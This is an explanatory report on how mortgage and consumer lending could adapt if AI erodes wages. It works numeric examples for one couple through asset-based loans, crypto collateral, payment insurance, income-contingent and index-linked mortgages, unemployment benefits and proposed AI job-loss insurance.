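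In a home equity investment, a company pays cash now for a share of the home's future value. An owner might receive $50,000 today and owe 20% of what the house is worth in ten years. If a $500,000 house grows in value by 3% a year, she will owe about $134,000, equivalent to 10.4% annual interest. If its price falls by 20% over the ten years, she will owe $80,000, or 4.8% a year. Tying the repayment to the house's price gives her some relief in a slump, but she has to repay the whole sum at once, and without a wage she will probably have to sell the house to do so.

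### Rent in place of wages

Some landlords get mortgages based on the property's rent, and the lender doesn't ask about their own pay. It calculates a debt service coverage ratio, which is the monthly rent divided by the combined monthly mortgage payment, property tax and insurance. A house that rents for $2,400 and costs $2,000 a month has a ratio of 1.2. Because these are business loans, the federal ability-to-repay rule doesn't apply. Lenders can also count rent when underwriting ordinary mortgages, under rules that Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-08)* (2026) reorganized in September.

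A landlord loan would let a laid-off engineer with a large down payment buy a rental property. But tenants mostly pay rent out of wages. If a broad fall in labor income pushed the rent down to $2,000, it would only just cover the loan payment, a ratio of 1.0, and an empty month would leave the owner short. The lender would have replaced the risk that one person loses a job with the risk that tenants in general earn less, which is harder to diversify.

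### Cryptocurrency as reserves

In June 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to propose ways of counting cryptocurrency as reserves. The order, quoted in Silvia's *FHFA Issues Directive for Fannie and Freddie to Consider Cryptocurrency as an Asset*, specifies that borrowers would not have to convert the holdings to dollars. Reserves show how long a household could keep paying, but they do not enter the debt-to-income ratio, so even if both companies followed the order in full, borrowers could not use cryptocurrency reserves in place of a salary.

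Fannie Mae appears not to have changed its rules yet. It accepts cryptocurrency for a down payment, closing costs or reserves only after the borrower has exchanged it for dollars. Its *Selling Policy Communications*, which summarizes each rule change, lists none on the subject in 2026 up to November 24. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) published a letter to the agency's director objecting that he had announced the order on social media, bypassing the usual public process, and that he chairs the boards of the companies receiving it.

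Lenders have found ways around the restriction. In February 2026, the lender Newrez began making crypto mortgages outside the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac system (Okoth, 2026, *Fannie Mae Breaks Tradition*). The mortgage company Better and the crypto exchange Coinbase instead designed a product that fits the existing rules, in which the buyer takes an ordinary Fannie Mae mortgage and a second loan, backed by cryptocurrency, for the down payment. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Crypto mortgage push tests Fannie Mae’s risk limits*, this doesn't mean Fannie Mae accepts crypto-backed mortgages. The first borrowers were a software engineer and a graduate student in Michigan who had savings in Bitcoin but too little cash (Inman, 2026).

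International Business Times UK's *US Homebuyers Can Now Pledge Crypto Assets for a Fannie Mae-Backed Mortgage* describes a buyer who pledges $250,000 of Bitcoin to borrow a $100,000 down payment on a $500,000 house. If the example couple bought their $500,000 house this way, they would owe its full price. If the second loan also cost 6.5% over 30 years, it would add $632 a month and raise their debt-to-income ratio from 36.3% to 42.6%. There is no margin call, but the Office of Senator Dick Durbin objects in a letter that buyers still owe the higher payments if the crypto loses its value. If the couple lost their pay after house prices had fallen by 20%, selling would bring in $376,000 against a debt of $500,000. They could clear the rest only if the Bitcoin was still worth at least about half its original value.

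### Who owns enough to borrow against

The case for asset-based credit is that savings already exist on the day of the loan, whereas the lender has to forecast thirty years of wages. An employer can't cut a borrower's savings, and the borrower can draw on them to avoid running out of cash, which is the main cause of default. It makes little sense to refuse someone credit for lack of a pay slip when they have sold a business or taken a large severance package.

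But most households own far too little. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, average family net worth was $1.06 million, but the median was $192,900, much of it in a home. About 58% of families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding among them was $52,000. Under Freddie Mac's new divisor, $52,000 that the owner could withdraw without a penalty would count as $289 of monthly income, enough to support about $20,600 of extra mortgage. According to the Fed's distributional accounts, the wealthiest tenth of households held about 87% of shares and mutual funds in 2025, and the bottom half held about 1%.

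First-time buyers would lose most from a switch to lending on wealth. The median renter in the 2022 survey had a net worth of $10,400, compared with $396,200 for the median homeowner. A renter with a good salary and small savings can buy a home today, but if lenders stopped counting her salary, she would usually need a gift or an inheritance.

Asset values can also fall along with wages. Between 2007 and 2009, US share prices fell by more than half, house prices fell by about a quarter over a somewhat longer period, and unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. A stock portfolio that counted as $5,000 of monthly income before such a fall in share prices would count as less than $2,500 after it. Lenders using assets would tighten credit when laid-off people most needed it, as lenders using wages do.

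### Would shares in AI firms make up for lost wages?

AI might break that pattern, because the same technology that reduces wages could raise profits. In the earlier example, labor's share of national income falls from 60% to 50% while the total stays the same, so wages fall by a sixth and income from capital rises by a quarter. The couple, who earn $120,000 a year, would lose $20,000 a year. If share prices also rose by a quarter, their $15,000 of shares would give them a one-time gain of $3,750. To replace all the lost wages, they would need about $80,000 a year of income from capital before the change, which at a 5% return means owning $1.6 million of assets.

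Investing only in AI firms could pay more. If those shares tripled, the same $15,000 would gain $30,000, or five months of the larger earner's salary. But the gains might go to private companies that the couple can't invest in, or to customers through lower prices. The timing could also be wrong, since investors may push up the shares years before the job goes. In Citrini Research's scenario, the hedge fails because share prices are down 38% while office workers are losing their jobs.

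Older studies reach opposite conclusions about whether shares hedge wage risk. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) estimated that good news for American shareholders has tended to be bad news for the value of people's future earnings, which would make shares a useful hedge. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007) modeled an economy in which wages and dividends move together over long periods, so that a young worker who buys shares adds to a risk she already has. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a working paper from August 2026 that applies the question to AI, cites both.

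People may not buy shares that hedge against falling wages, even if the hedge works. Massa and Simonov (2006) found that Swedish investors tended to buy shares related to their own line of work. A software engineer who does this is protected if AI raises her employer's profits, but loses on both her wages and her shares if AI makes its product worthless. Since few borrowers would hold a large enough hedge, a lender would be unwise to assume that rising share prices will protect its mortgage book from falling wages.

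### When the house is the only evidence

A lender that relies only on collateral can profit from a loan that the borrower cannot repay. In the expected-loss formula, the probability of default makes no difference if the loss given default is zero. Before the mid-1990s, some American lenders made a business of seeking out people with a lot of home equity and little income, many of them elderly, and charging high fees to refinance them repeatedly. Critics called the practice equity stripping.

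Suppose a widow with an income of $1,200 a month owns a $200,000 house and borrows $60,000 against it. The lender adds a 10% fee to the balance and charges 13% interest, so she owes $66,000 and must pay $730 a month. When she falls behind, the lender refinances the loan twice, adding another 10% fee each time. She now owes almost $80,000, including nearly $20,000 in fees, before counting any missed interest. If she defaults, the house is still worth more than twice the debt.

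Congress responded with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, which set limits on high-cost mortgages and barred lenders from routinely making them without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The abuses continued, partly because many lenders priced loans just below the law's thresholds for high-cost mortgages. A federal study of Baltimore in 2000 found that subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit) made up about a fifth of mortgages and nearly half of foreclosure filings. These figures cover all subprime lending, so they don't show how many of the foreclosures resulted from equity stripping.

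The Dodd-Frank Act later tightened the limits. A first mortgage now generally counts as high-cost if its APR is more than 6.5 percentage points above the average prime offer rate, or if upfront fees exceed 5% of the loan. The lender must then check the borrower's ability to repay, may not add the fees to the balance or charge a prepayment penalty, and cannot make the loan until an independent counselor has advised the borrower. Unlike the general ability-to-repay rule, these limits cover home equity lines, but they exempt reverse mortgages.

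A broad fall in wages would create many more potential victims for predatory lenders, who look for borrowers such as a laid-off homeowner with $200,000 of equity and no pay. It would also create pressure to relax lending rules, some of it reasonable. A couple who need $20,000 to get through the months before their house sells are better off with a loan than with a foreclosure. US law already leaves room for such loans. It exempts short bridge loans from the general ability-to-repay rule, and the rule itself permits asset depletion, in which lenders count a borrower's assets as a source of repayment.

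### Borrowing against public transfers

If wages became unreliable for many people, governments might replace some of the lost income with pensions, benefits or a universal dividend. Households can already qualify for a mortgage with Social Security income. Fannie Mae's *Social Security Income* (2026) requires no minimum history of payments, and it accepts a recent award letter before the benefit starts, provided payments begin by the date of the first mortgage payment. For retirement or long-term disability benefits on the borrower's own record, the lender need not verify that payments will continue unless it has reason to doubt it. Benefits drawn on someone else's record must continue for at least three years, so a widow can't count payments for a sixteen-year-old child that will stop when the child turns eighteen.

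Lenders can't discount income because it comes from public assistance, and tax treatment can make it count for more than the same amount in wages. If a borrower proves that income is tax-free and likely to stay so, Fannie Mae adds 25% to it, so a tax-free benefit of $2,000 counts as $2,500.

The larger obstacle is that the transfers are small. The average retired worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security at the start of 2026. With a 45% debt-to-income limit and $600 a month of property tax and insurance, two such benefits would support a mortgage of about $200,000, half the size of the couple's. A universal dividend of $1,000 a month for each adult would support only about $47,000 on the same terms. The dividend would be more useful for keeping up payments on an existing loan. If the couple lost the larger salary, it would reduce their monthly shortfall from $3,128 to $1,128,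 and their savings would last just over 13 months instead of 4.8.

A dividend would also have to be likely to continue for at least three years. If it had no end date and a documented history, a lender could presume that it would continue, as with wages. If Congress created it for four years, lenders could count it only during the first year, because after that less than three years would remain. Unemployment benefits, which usually last up to 26 weeks, can't meet the three-year test unless they recur, as they do for some seasonal workers. Some benefit programs also limit the savings that lenders want borrowers to have. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, generally allows a couple only $3,000 in countable assets.

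Lenders can count some income when approving a loan that they cannot seize after a default. A lender that wins a lawsuit over an unpaid card can generally take up to 25% of a worker's take-home pay, but federal law bars private creditors from taking Social Security, and banks must automatically protect two months of deposited benefits. This matters little to mortgage lenders, because they can take the house, and slightly more to card issuers. If 4% of cardholders defaulted and the protection raised issuers' loss given default from 85% to 95%, their expected loss would rise from 3.4% to 3.8% of the balance.

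A government could make its dividend easier to borrow against by letting people pledge future payments. A lender charging 8% would pay about $120,000 today for the right to collect $1,000 a month for 20 years. Someone who sold their payments this way and spent the money would have no dividend for those 20 years, which defeats the purpose of a guaranteed income. Social Security's rule against pledging benefits seems the better model, even though it makes unsecured credit slightly more expensive.

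Lenders can't diversify away the risk that a legislature will cut a public dividend, because one vote would reduce every borrower's income on the same day. This has happened on a small scale in Alaska, which since 1982 has paid residents a yearly dividend linked to its oil wealth fund. Private creditors can seize up to 80% of it. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the funding, and each person received $1,022 instead of roughly twice as much. Politicians have set the amount each year since then, and it was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A lender that averaged the 2022 and 2023 dividends would have counted $766 a month of income for a family of four, but in 2025 that family received $333 a month.

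## Credit that insures the borrower's income

Few households own enough to replace a salary, and most public transfers are too small to support a mortgage. A borrower could instead insure the income, either by buying a separate policy that makes the loan payments when pay stops or by taking a loan whose payment falls automatically. The insurer or lender then takes the loss. It can do this cheaply when borrowers lose income separately, but it may not survive if many lose income at once.

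### Policies that make the payments

Mortgage payment protection insurance pays the monthly mortgage bill for a limited time, often six to twelve months, after a layoff, illness or accident. It differs from private mortgage insurance, which pays the lender after a foreclosure. US banks have also sold debt cancellation and debt suspension contracts, in which the bank itself agrees, for a fee, to write off part of a debt or pause payments if the borrower loses a job.

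Credit card customers got little for these fees. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that customers of the nine largest card issuers received 21 cents in benefits for every dollar they paid in 2009. Jones Day's *Cost-Benefit Consideration in Regulating Debt Protection Products* (2011) puts the totals at $2.4 billion in fees, $518 million in benefits and $1.3 billion in profit. About 5.3% of customers received a benefit, worth $607 on average. These figures imply the average customer paid about $149 a year for an expected benefit of about $32.

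Customers could hardly compare plans before buying. According to CBS News' *Another Credit Card Gotcha*, seven of the nine issuers told GAO callers they would not reveal a plan's terms until the customer enrolled. Issuers paid about 70% of claims and denied 24%. They made more than half of those denials because the customer couldn't or wouldn't supply documents, such as proof of an involuntary job loss. Some plans suspended payments for up to 24 months for a disability but only one month for other events.

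Britain had a much larger scandal, in which banks sold tens of millions of payment protection policies with loans and credit cards, many of them to people who could never claim, such as the self-employed and the retired. Some banks added the whole premium to the loan and charged interest on it. In one case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2014, a borrower paid £5,780 for cover on a £34,000 loan, and 71.8% of the premium was commission. Lenders paid customers more than £38 billion in compensation, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. British lenders must now wait at least seven days after a loan sale before offering the insurance, so that customers can shop around.

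The profits came largely from selling to borrowers who were thinking about the loan, not the insurance. A fairer sales process would have made the policies much cheaper, but it wouldn't have settled whether private insurers can cover job loss at all.

### What fair cover would cost

The example couple's housing payment is $3,128 a month, or $37,536 a year. Without any allowance for the insurer's costs, the yearly premium is

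premium = chance of a claim × months covered × monthly payment.

Suppose that in ordinary times the couple has a 3% chance each year of a job loss lasting six months. The annual premium is 0.03 × 6 × $3,128 = $563, or 1.5% of their housing payments. If the insurer paid out only 21 cents per dollar of premiums, as the card issuers did, it would charge $2,681.

Suppose AI raises the chance of a claim to 15% and people stay out of work for at least the twelve months the policy covers. The premium becomes 0.15 × 12 × $3,128 = $5,630, or 15% of the couple's housing payments. This is ten times as high as before, because claims are five times as likely and last twice as long. The premium would add $469 a month to the couple's bills and raise their debt-to-income ratio from 36.3% to 41%.

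A lender could build the cover into the interest rate instead. On a $400,000 loan, cover priced at $563 a year would add about 0.14 percentage points to the rate, and cover priced at $5,630 would add about 1.4 points. The couple's rate was already 0.3 points above the average prime offer rate, so the more expensive cover would widen the gap to 1.7 points and the lender would lose its safe harbor, unless other lenders raised their rates too.

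### Why private insurers rarely sell it

Workers often know better than an insurer whether they will lose their jobs. An insurer that charges everyone the average price therefore attracts mainly people who expect to claim, a problem called adverse selection.

Suppose an insurer offers the six-month cover to 1,000 workers. Of these, 700 have a 1% chance of losing their job within a year, 200 have a 4% chance and 100 have a 15% chance. The average is 3%, so the insurer charges $563 a year. If no worker will pay more than 50% above what they expect to collect, the 700 safest workers leave, because they expect to collect only $188. The remaining 300 have an average risk of 7.7%, so the price rises to $1,439. This is almost twice the $751 that the middle group expects to collect, so they leave too. Only the 100 riskiest workers are left, at a price of $2,815 each.

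In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), Hendren tested whether this happens in practice, using surveys that asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs. In an earlier draft, *Private Information and Unemployment Insurance* (2015), he showed that the answers contained information an insurer could not get from a worker's observable characteristics. He estimated that a private market could exist only if people accepted a markup of at least 75%, far more than they seemed willing to pay.

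The 2017 paper looks more closely at willingness to pay. Before a job ends, people who learn that a layoff may be coming cut their spending, and their spouses work more. Comparing spending just before and just after a layoff therefore understates how much the loss hurts. After correcting for this, Hendren found that people valued insurance more than earlier studies had suggested, but not enough to outweigh the selection problem, so private policies would be unprofitable.

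Insurers can limit adverse selection by refusing claims in the first months of a policy, or by selling to a whole group at once. Selling cover with a loan also helps, because most people take out a mortgage to buy a house, not because they expect a layoff. But British banks exploited customers who bought cover this way. The Federal Reserve (2012) notes that US debt protection typically cost the same regardless of age, sex or health, which made it a better deal for customers in poor health. Because of the resulting adverse selection and the small size of the contracts, some argued for simpler sales methods to reduce costs.

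AI might change the selection problem. The insurer knows which occupations are exposed to AI and can price that risk, but a worker has an advantage if she knows that her own team has begun handing its work to AI agents.

In a broad fall in labor income, the main problem would be many customers claiming at once, rather than adverse selection. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers like the couple, and one year in ten is the bad case above. The average premium has to be about $1,070 (0.9 × $563 + 0.1 × $5,630). In a bad year, the insurer collects $10.7 million and pays out $56.3 million, so it needs $45.6 million in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each premium rises by $365 to about $1,435, which makes the insurance expensive but still possible to offer.

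The insurance works only if the bad year ends. If 15% of customers lost their jobs every year, the insurer would raise the price at the next renewal or stop selling the cover, as many British insurers did with new redundancy policies in spring 2020. A customer who had already claimed would run out of benefits after twelve months. The benefits would still give the couple time to sell the house, but wouldn't let them keep it.

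### Loans repaid from a share of income

Under income-contingent repayment, the payment rises and falls with the borrower's income, so the borrower doesn't need to make a claim. Governments already lend to students this way. The US Repayment Assistance Plan, which opened in July 2026, charges 1% to 10% of yearly income, depending on how much the borrower earns. A single borrower with the same $72,000 salary as the couple's larger earner would pay 7%, or $420 a month. If the salary fell to $42,000, the payment would be 4%, or $140 a month.

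The rate applies to all of the borrower's income, so someone whose pay rises from $80,000 to $80,001 moves from 7% to 8% and owes $800 a year more. Australia's student loans long had similar steps, which let researchers test whether borrowers earn less in order to repay less. de Silva (2025), in *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment*, studied a change in the Australian schedule and found that they do. The response was larger among people who could easily change their hours, were short of cash, or were unlikely ever to repay in full. The last group has the most to gain from earning less, because they probably won't have to make up the smaller payments later.

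The government bears the cost through lower repayments and less tax (Stanford, 2025). But borrowers' responses were modest. De Silva estimated that replacing fixed payments with the best income-contingent schedule would raise borrowers' welfare by the equivalent of 1.3% more lifetime consumption, at no extra cost to the government.

Private investors have offered students a similar deal, the income-share agreement, in which the student pays a fixed percentage of earnings for a set number of years and owes no balance. At 5% of income for ten years, a student who will earn $60,000 a year pays $30,000 in total, and one who will earn $30,000 a year pays $15,000. Investors who can't tell them apart can advance each about $22,500, ignoring interest. Students who expect the higher salary would lose by accepting, so most of those who sign up expect the lower one.

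Herbst and Hendren (2024), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, measured adverse selection by comparing what students expected with what later happened to them. To offset it, a typical student would have to repay $1.64 in present value for every $1 received. Students dislike risk, but not enough to accept those terms, which would explain why the market hardly exists. Herbst and Hendren judged other explanations, such as students working less or being too optimistic, less likely.

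Yale University ran into the same trouble in the 1970s. Under its loan plan, borrowers paid a share of their income until their whole group had repaid its debt, and high earners could leave early by paying 150% of what they owed. Graduates who stayed had to cover the debts of those who didn't pay. Yale closed the plan to new students within a decade and eventually cancelled the remaining debts.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz lists three limits on a private market in income-contingent loans: enforcement, adverse selection, and borrowers' weaker incentive to earn. A government can enforce the contract more cheaply because it already collects income tax. He also sees no reason to limit these loans to education.

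Suppose the couple had an income-contingent mortgage. Their $2,528 payment is 25.3% of their income, so the contract could set the payment at that share of their income each month. If the larger earner lost the $6,000 job, the payment would fall to $1,011, and their monthly shortfall would be $1,611 instead of $3,128.

The lender can probably get that money back if the job loss lasts six months. If the larger earner instead takes a permanent pay cut to $3,500 a month, the household's payment falls to $1,896. Interest on $400,000 at 6.5% is $2,167 a month, so the debt grows even though the couple pays on time. After five years they owe about $419,000, compared with $374,400 on an ordinary loan. Someone eventually has to write off the difference unless the house gains enough value to cover it.

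An income-contingent loan also ties the lender's revenue to wages. If a fall in the labor share cut everyone's pay by a sixth, a lender with 1,000 such mortgages would have almost no defaults, but it would collect $25.3 million a year instead of $30.3 million until pay recovered. A lender with ordinary mortgages would lose little at first, because a household that loses a sixth of its pay can usually still make the payment.

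### Mortgages tied to an index

A lender can tie payments to something no single borrower controls, so that borrowers aren't rewarded for earning less. In 2008 the economist Robert Shiller proposed a "continuous-workout mortgage", which would automatically adjust payments to changes in economic conditions, such as house prices or incomes in the borrower's occupation or region. If an index of programmers' pay fell by 20%, a programmer's $2,528 payment would fall to $2,022, whether or not her own pay had fallen.

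An index of average pay can miss the loss it is supposed to measure, because AI has so far affected hiring more than pay. Average pay among programmers who still have jobs could hold steady while thousands of others are out of work. An index of total wages paid in an occupation would be a better choice because it also falls when jobs disappear.

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi proposed tying mortgage payments to house prices. Equitable Growth's *Shared responsibility mortgages* explains that lowering the payment when prices fall is meant to preserve some of the owner's housing wealth and keep spending from collapsing. The payment returns to its original level when local prices recover, and the lender gets a share of any gain when the owner sells. After a 20% price fall, the couple would in effect owe $320,000 instead of $400,000. A sale would bring in $376,000 after costs and leave them $56,000,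 whereas with an ordinary mortgage they would be $24,000 short. But the contract doesn't help a couple who lose a job while house prices are stable.

Tying payments to interest rates is simpler, since adjustable-rate mortgages already do it. Guren, Krishnamurthy and McQuade (2019), in *Mortgage Design in an Equilibrium Model of the Housing Market*, simulated a crisis like that of 2007–09. With adjustable-rate mortgages instead of fixed-rate ones, 23% fewer households defaulted and house prices fell by 2.24 percentage points less. Adjustable rates fell automatically, while owners with fixed rates had to refinance to get a lower rate, which underwater owners couldn't do.

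Guren and colleagues found that the timing of mortgage relief mattered more than its total value. They compared two fixed-rate mortgages with emergency options, one that let borrowers switch to an adjustable rate in a crisis and one that let them refinance at the current fixed rate even if they were underwater. Both cost the lender about the same, but the switch to an adjustable rate reduced defaults three times as much because it concentrated the savings in the months when borrowers were short of cash.

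Adjustable rates can also hurt borrowers in an inflationary crisis, when rates could rise while real incomes fell. The fixed-rate mortgage with an option to switch did much better in that case. Current inflation makes this a concern. Borrowers also took on more debt when they expected the central bank to rescue them, which undid some of the benefit.

In *Structuring Mortgages for Macroeconomic Stability*, Campbell, Clara and Cocco studied an adjustable-rate mortgage with an option to pay only interest during a recession and repay the principal over a longer period. They found that the option stabilized household spending over the business cycle. On its own, it saves the couple little, because in the early years of a 30-year loan at 6.5% most of the payment is interest. It is worth much more once rates have fallen.

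The table applies these designs to the couple after the higher earner loses their job. The calculations use an adjustable rate of 3% in a slump and a 20% fall in the house price or pay index.

| Mortgage | What has to happen first | Monthly loan payment | Monthly shortfall | Months that $15,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed rate | Nothing | $2,528 | $3,128 | 4.8 |
| Interest-only option at 6.5% | A recession | $2,167 | $2,767 | 5.4 |
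| Tied to house prices or an occupation's pay | The index falls 20% | $2,022 | $2,622 | 5.7 |
| Adjustable rate | Rates fall to 3% | $1,686 | $2,286 | 6.6 |
| Income-contingent | The couple's income falls | $1,011 | $1,611 | 9.3 |
| Adjustable rate with interest-only option | Rates fall to 3% in a recession | $1,000 | $1,600 | 9.4 |

The best of these designs roughly doubles the time the couple has to find work or sell. None of them eliminates the couple's shortfall, which would be $600 a month even with no mortgage payment.

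### When the lender takes the loss

In *Financial Fragility with SAM?*, Greenwald, Landvoigt and Van Nieuwerburgh (2018) asked what would happen to banks if they shared house price losses with borrowers through shared appreciation mortgages (SAMs), whose payments rise and fall with house prices. In their model of the US economy, banks fund mortgages with deposits and fail if their losses exceed their capital, leaving taxpayers to repay the depositors.

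If mortgage payments followed national house prices, nearly 40% of banks failed when a crisis began, and the bailout required a tax equal to 8% of GDP. Defaults fell only modestly. Borrowers were worse off than with ordinary mortgages, because they paid higher interest rates and part of the bailout. Bank owners were better off on average, because they collected more in good times and left taxpayers with much of the loss in bad ones.

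Banks have little capital, so they could fail if mortgage balances fell with house prices. Suppose a bank has $100 of mortgages, funded by $93 of deposits and $7 of shareholders' money. If house prices fall by 20% and every mortgage balance falls by the same percentage, the bank loses $20 and fails. With ordinary mortgages, the same fall in prices might lead 10% of borrowers to default and cost the bank 40% of each of those loans, so it loses $4 and survives. The down payments and wages of the other 90% of borrowers protect it.

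By contrast, tying payments to how local house prices moved relative to the national average eliminated up to half of mortgage defaults and made bank failures rarer. When prices fell much further in Las Vegas than in Boston, Las Vegas borrowers would have owed less and Boston borrowers more, so a bank with loans in both cities would roughly break even. A version in which payments could fall but never rise also reduced defaults sharply, but mostly because households borrowed less.

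The same reasoning probably applies to wages, although Greenwald and colleagues modeled only house prices. A bank could tie each mortgage's payments to the gap between pay in the borrower's occupation and average pay. If AI lowered accountants' pay and raised electricians' pay, the electricians' larger payments would cover the accountants' smaller ones. Electricians would have to agree before anyone knew which occupation would gain, and some would refinance into an ordinary mortgage as soon as they found out. If AI lowered pay in nearly every occupation, the gaps would barely change and the contract would give almost no relief. Tying payments to average pay would give relief, but the banks would bear the whole loss.

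In Piskorski and Tchistyi's model (*An Equilibrium Model of Housing and Mortgage Markets with State-Contingent Lending Contracts*), the best contract ties payments to both average wages and house prices if lenders know how much each borrower values owning a home. When lenders don't know this, the resulting contract mainly insures the borrower's home equity.

Banks could carry more of the risk if they had more capital, or they could sell it to investors who don't rely on deposits. Columbia Business School says in a summary of the SAM study that regulators would probably have to change how they measure and manage risk in the financial sector. An adjustable-rate mortgage is easier on banks than a loan tied to house prices or wages, because the interest banks pay on deposits falls along with the interest they collect.

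### Unemployment benefits, payment pauses and state loans

Unemployment insurance avoids adverse selection because workers can't opt out, and the federal government can borrow to pay benefits in a bad year. It also protects lenders. *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2018) compared states with more and less generous benefits and estimated that benefit extensions during the Great Recession prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. Benefits helped even borrowers who were deeply underwater, which fits the evidence that most people default because they run out of cash.

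The protection depends heavily on where the borrower lives. Massachusetts replaces about half of a worker's pay, so the larger earner would get about $3,000 a month for up to 26 weeks, or $18,000. With that and their savings, the couple could last about ten and a half months. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for as few as 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total, so the couple would last less than six months.

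Many people who lose a job receive no unemployment insurance. In an experiment with 50,000 people who were probably unemployed, McQuillan and Moore (2026), in *Barriers to Benefits*, found that letters about the insurance led more people to apply and receive benefits, especially low-wage workers. Some people had therefore been missing out only because they lacked information. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 had not risen with unemployment. Self-employed and gig workers generally don't qualify, so the insurance protects lenders least on loans to people whose income is already irregular.

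Lenders can also postpone payments. In 2020 Congress let anyone with a federally backed mortgage pause payments for up to a year, without proof of hardship, and regulators later extended this to 18 months for many borrowers. About 8.5% of mortgages were in forbearance at the peak in June 2020, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association. Most borrowers could move the missed payments to the end of the loan without interest. For the couple, a year's pause would postpone $37,536, which they would repay when they sold or refinanced.

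The payment pause worked because most borrowers' incomes recovered. A borrower whose income doesn't recover leaves forbearance with the same monthly payment and a larger debt, and may have missed the best months to sell the home.

Since 1983, Pennsylvania has lent money to homeowners who fall behind on their mortgages. Its Homeowners' Emergency Mortgage Assistance Program, or HEMAP, brings the mortgage up to date and can then help with monthly payments for up to 24 months, or 36 when unemployment is high. The $60,000 limit would cover 19 months of the couple's housing costs. Applicants must have lost income through no fault of their own and have a reasonable prospect of resuming full payments within that time. The second condition protects the state's money, but it would exclude people whose occupation was disappearing. In 2010 Congress provided $1 billion to copy the program in other states,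 and about half went unspent, partly because the application rules were strict.

For a lasting loss of pay, a more useful remedy is a loan modification, in which the lender permanently changes the terms. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aim to cut the payment by 20%, which would lower the couple's from $2,528 to $2,022. Extending the loan to 40 years at 6.5% would save only about $186 a month. To reach the target without a lower rate, the lender would also have to defer about $54,000 of the balance, interest-free, until the couple sold or refinanced. If the larger earner's pay had fallen to $3,500 a month, the modified loan would leave the couple $878 a month after debts and living costs, before tax, instead of $372. If that pay had stopped, they would still be $2,622 a month short.

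Relief for riskier borrowers has become harder to get. The FHA ended its pandemic options in 2025 and since February 2026 has generally allowed a borrower only one permanent fix every 24 months. In May 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs closed a program that bought troubled loans and lowered their rates. Congress then authorized a replacement that moves missed payments into a second loan. The FHA's limit makes sense when people repeatedly fall behind for the same reason, but someone who lost two jobs to AI within two years could be refused a second permanent fix.

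Foreclosure will at some point cost the lender less than waiting. In the earlier example, the lender loses $100,000 when the couple defaults. Covering their housing costs would use up that sum in about two years and eight months, so a lender that expected the loss of income to last longer would prefer to foreclose. The main argument for public money is that the lender would ignore the harm to the couple and their neighbors.

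### Insurance against AI

In May 2025 the start-up Singularity announced what it described as the first income-protection policy for jobs lost to AI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI job loss insurance unveiled by YC-backed Singularity* (2025). Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reports that the policy, SingularityShield, would pay only if the company's own index of AI displacement passed an agreed level and the customer was laid off. The customer would then get up to half of their net pay for three, six or twelve months.

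With a published index, the insurer doesn't have to work out why each customer lost a job. But many claims would arrive together, because nobody can claim until the index is high. An insurer would need far more capital to cover these claims than to cover ordinary layoffs. At launch, Singularity said only that it would partner with insurers and reinsurers. The benefit is also too small and ends too soon to support a mortgage. If the higher earner took home $4,700 a month, the benefit would be half of that, $2,350, which would cover about three quarters of the couple's shortfall for a year at most.

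The economist Robin Hanson proposes a way to insure workers against automation without an insurer. A financial firm would buy shares in worldwide stock, bond and property funds and split each share into two claims. One pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a certain date, and the other pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second. Because the assets are set aside in advance, this avoids the main weakness of every private policy described so far, which is the risk that the insurer goes bankrupt when payouts come due.

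Suppose a fund share costs $100 and traders price the chance of mass job loss at 5%. The workers' claim then costs about $5. In the event of mass job loss it pays a full share, worth about twenty times the claim's price if the fund keeps its value. To pay off their $400,000 mortgage that way, the couple would need about $20,000 of claims, which is more than their savings. They would have to buy new claims when the date passed.

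Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 salary against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That premium covers one year of lost wages. Replacing 20 years of pay, discounted at 5% a year, would take about $374,000, so insuring against permanent job loss would cost about $3,740 a year.

His example trigger is also extreme, requiring labor force participation to fall from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The claims would pay nothing at 10% unemployment, although they might gain value if traders became more worried. A milder trigger would help more borrowers but make the claims cost more. Banks could also buy the claims, since a bank with many mortgages to office workers would lose money in the same event. This would shift some of the risk that now falls on depositors and taxpayers to investors in AI's success.

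Other proposals would make insurance public and compulsory. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) suggests that all workers, including freelancers, should join a fund to which companies with high AI use contribute more. Universal membership would solve the selection problem, but AI use is a poor measure of displacement because companies also use AI to help employees do more. The proposal would also require people who received benefits and earned more than $400,000 within the next five years to repay a share of their income. Few laid-off workers would earn that much, so this would raise very little.

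In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions and other worker organizations run funds alongside the state systems, paid for by payroll contributions and federal subsidies. Workers could choose which fund to join. He mainly aims to strengthen unions and improve help with retraining and job searches. In a broad wage loss, payroll contributions would fall as claims rose, so the subsidies would have to cover the difference.

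The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes programs reserved for workers displaced by AI and proposes repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. This seems better for protecting credit. A missed mortgage payment costs the lender the same whatever caused the layoff, and it is often hard to tell whether AI was the cause. A general program also protects people laid off because their employers' customers lost their own jobs.

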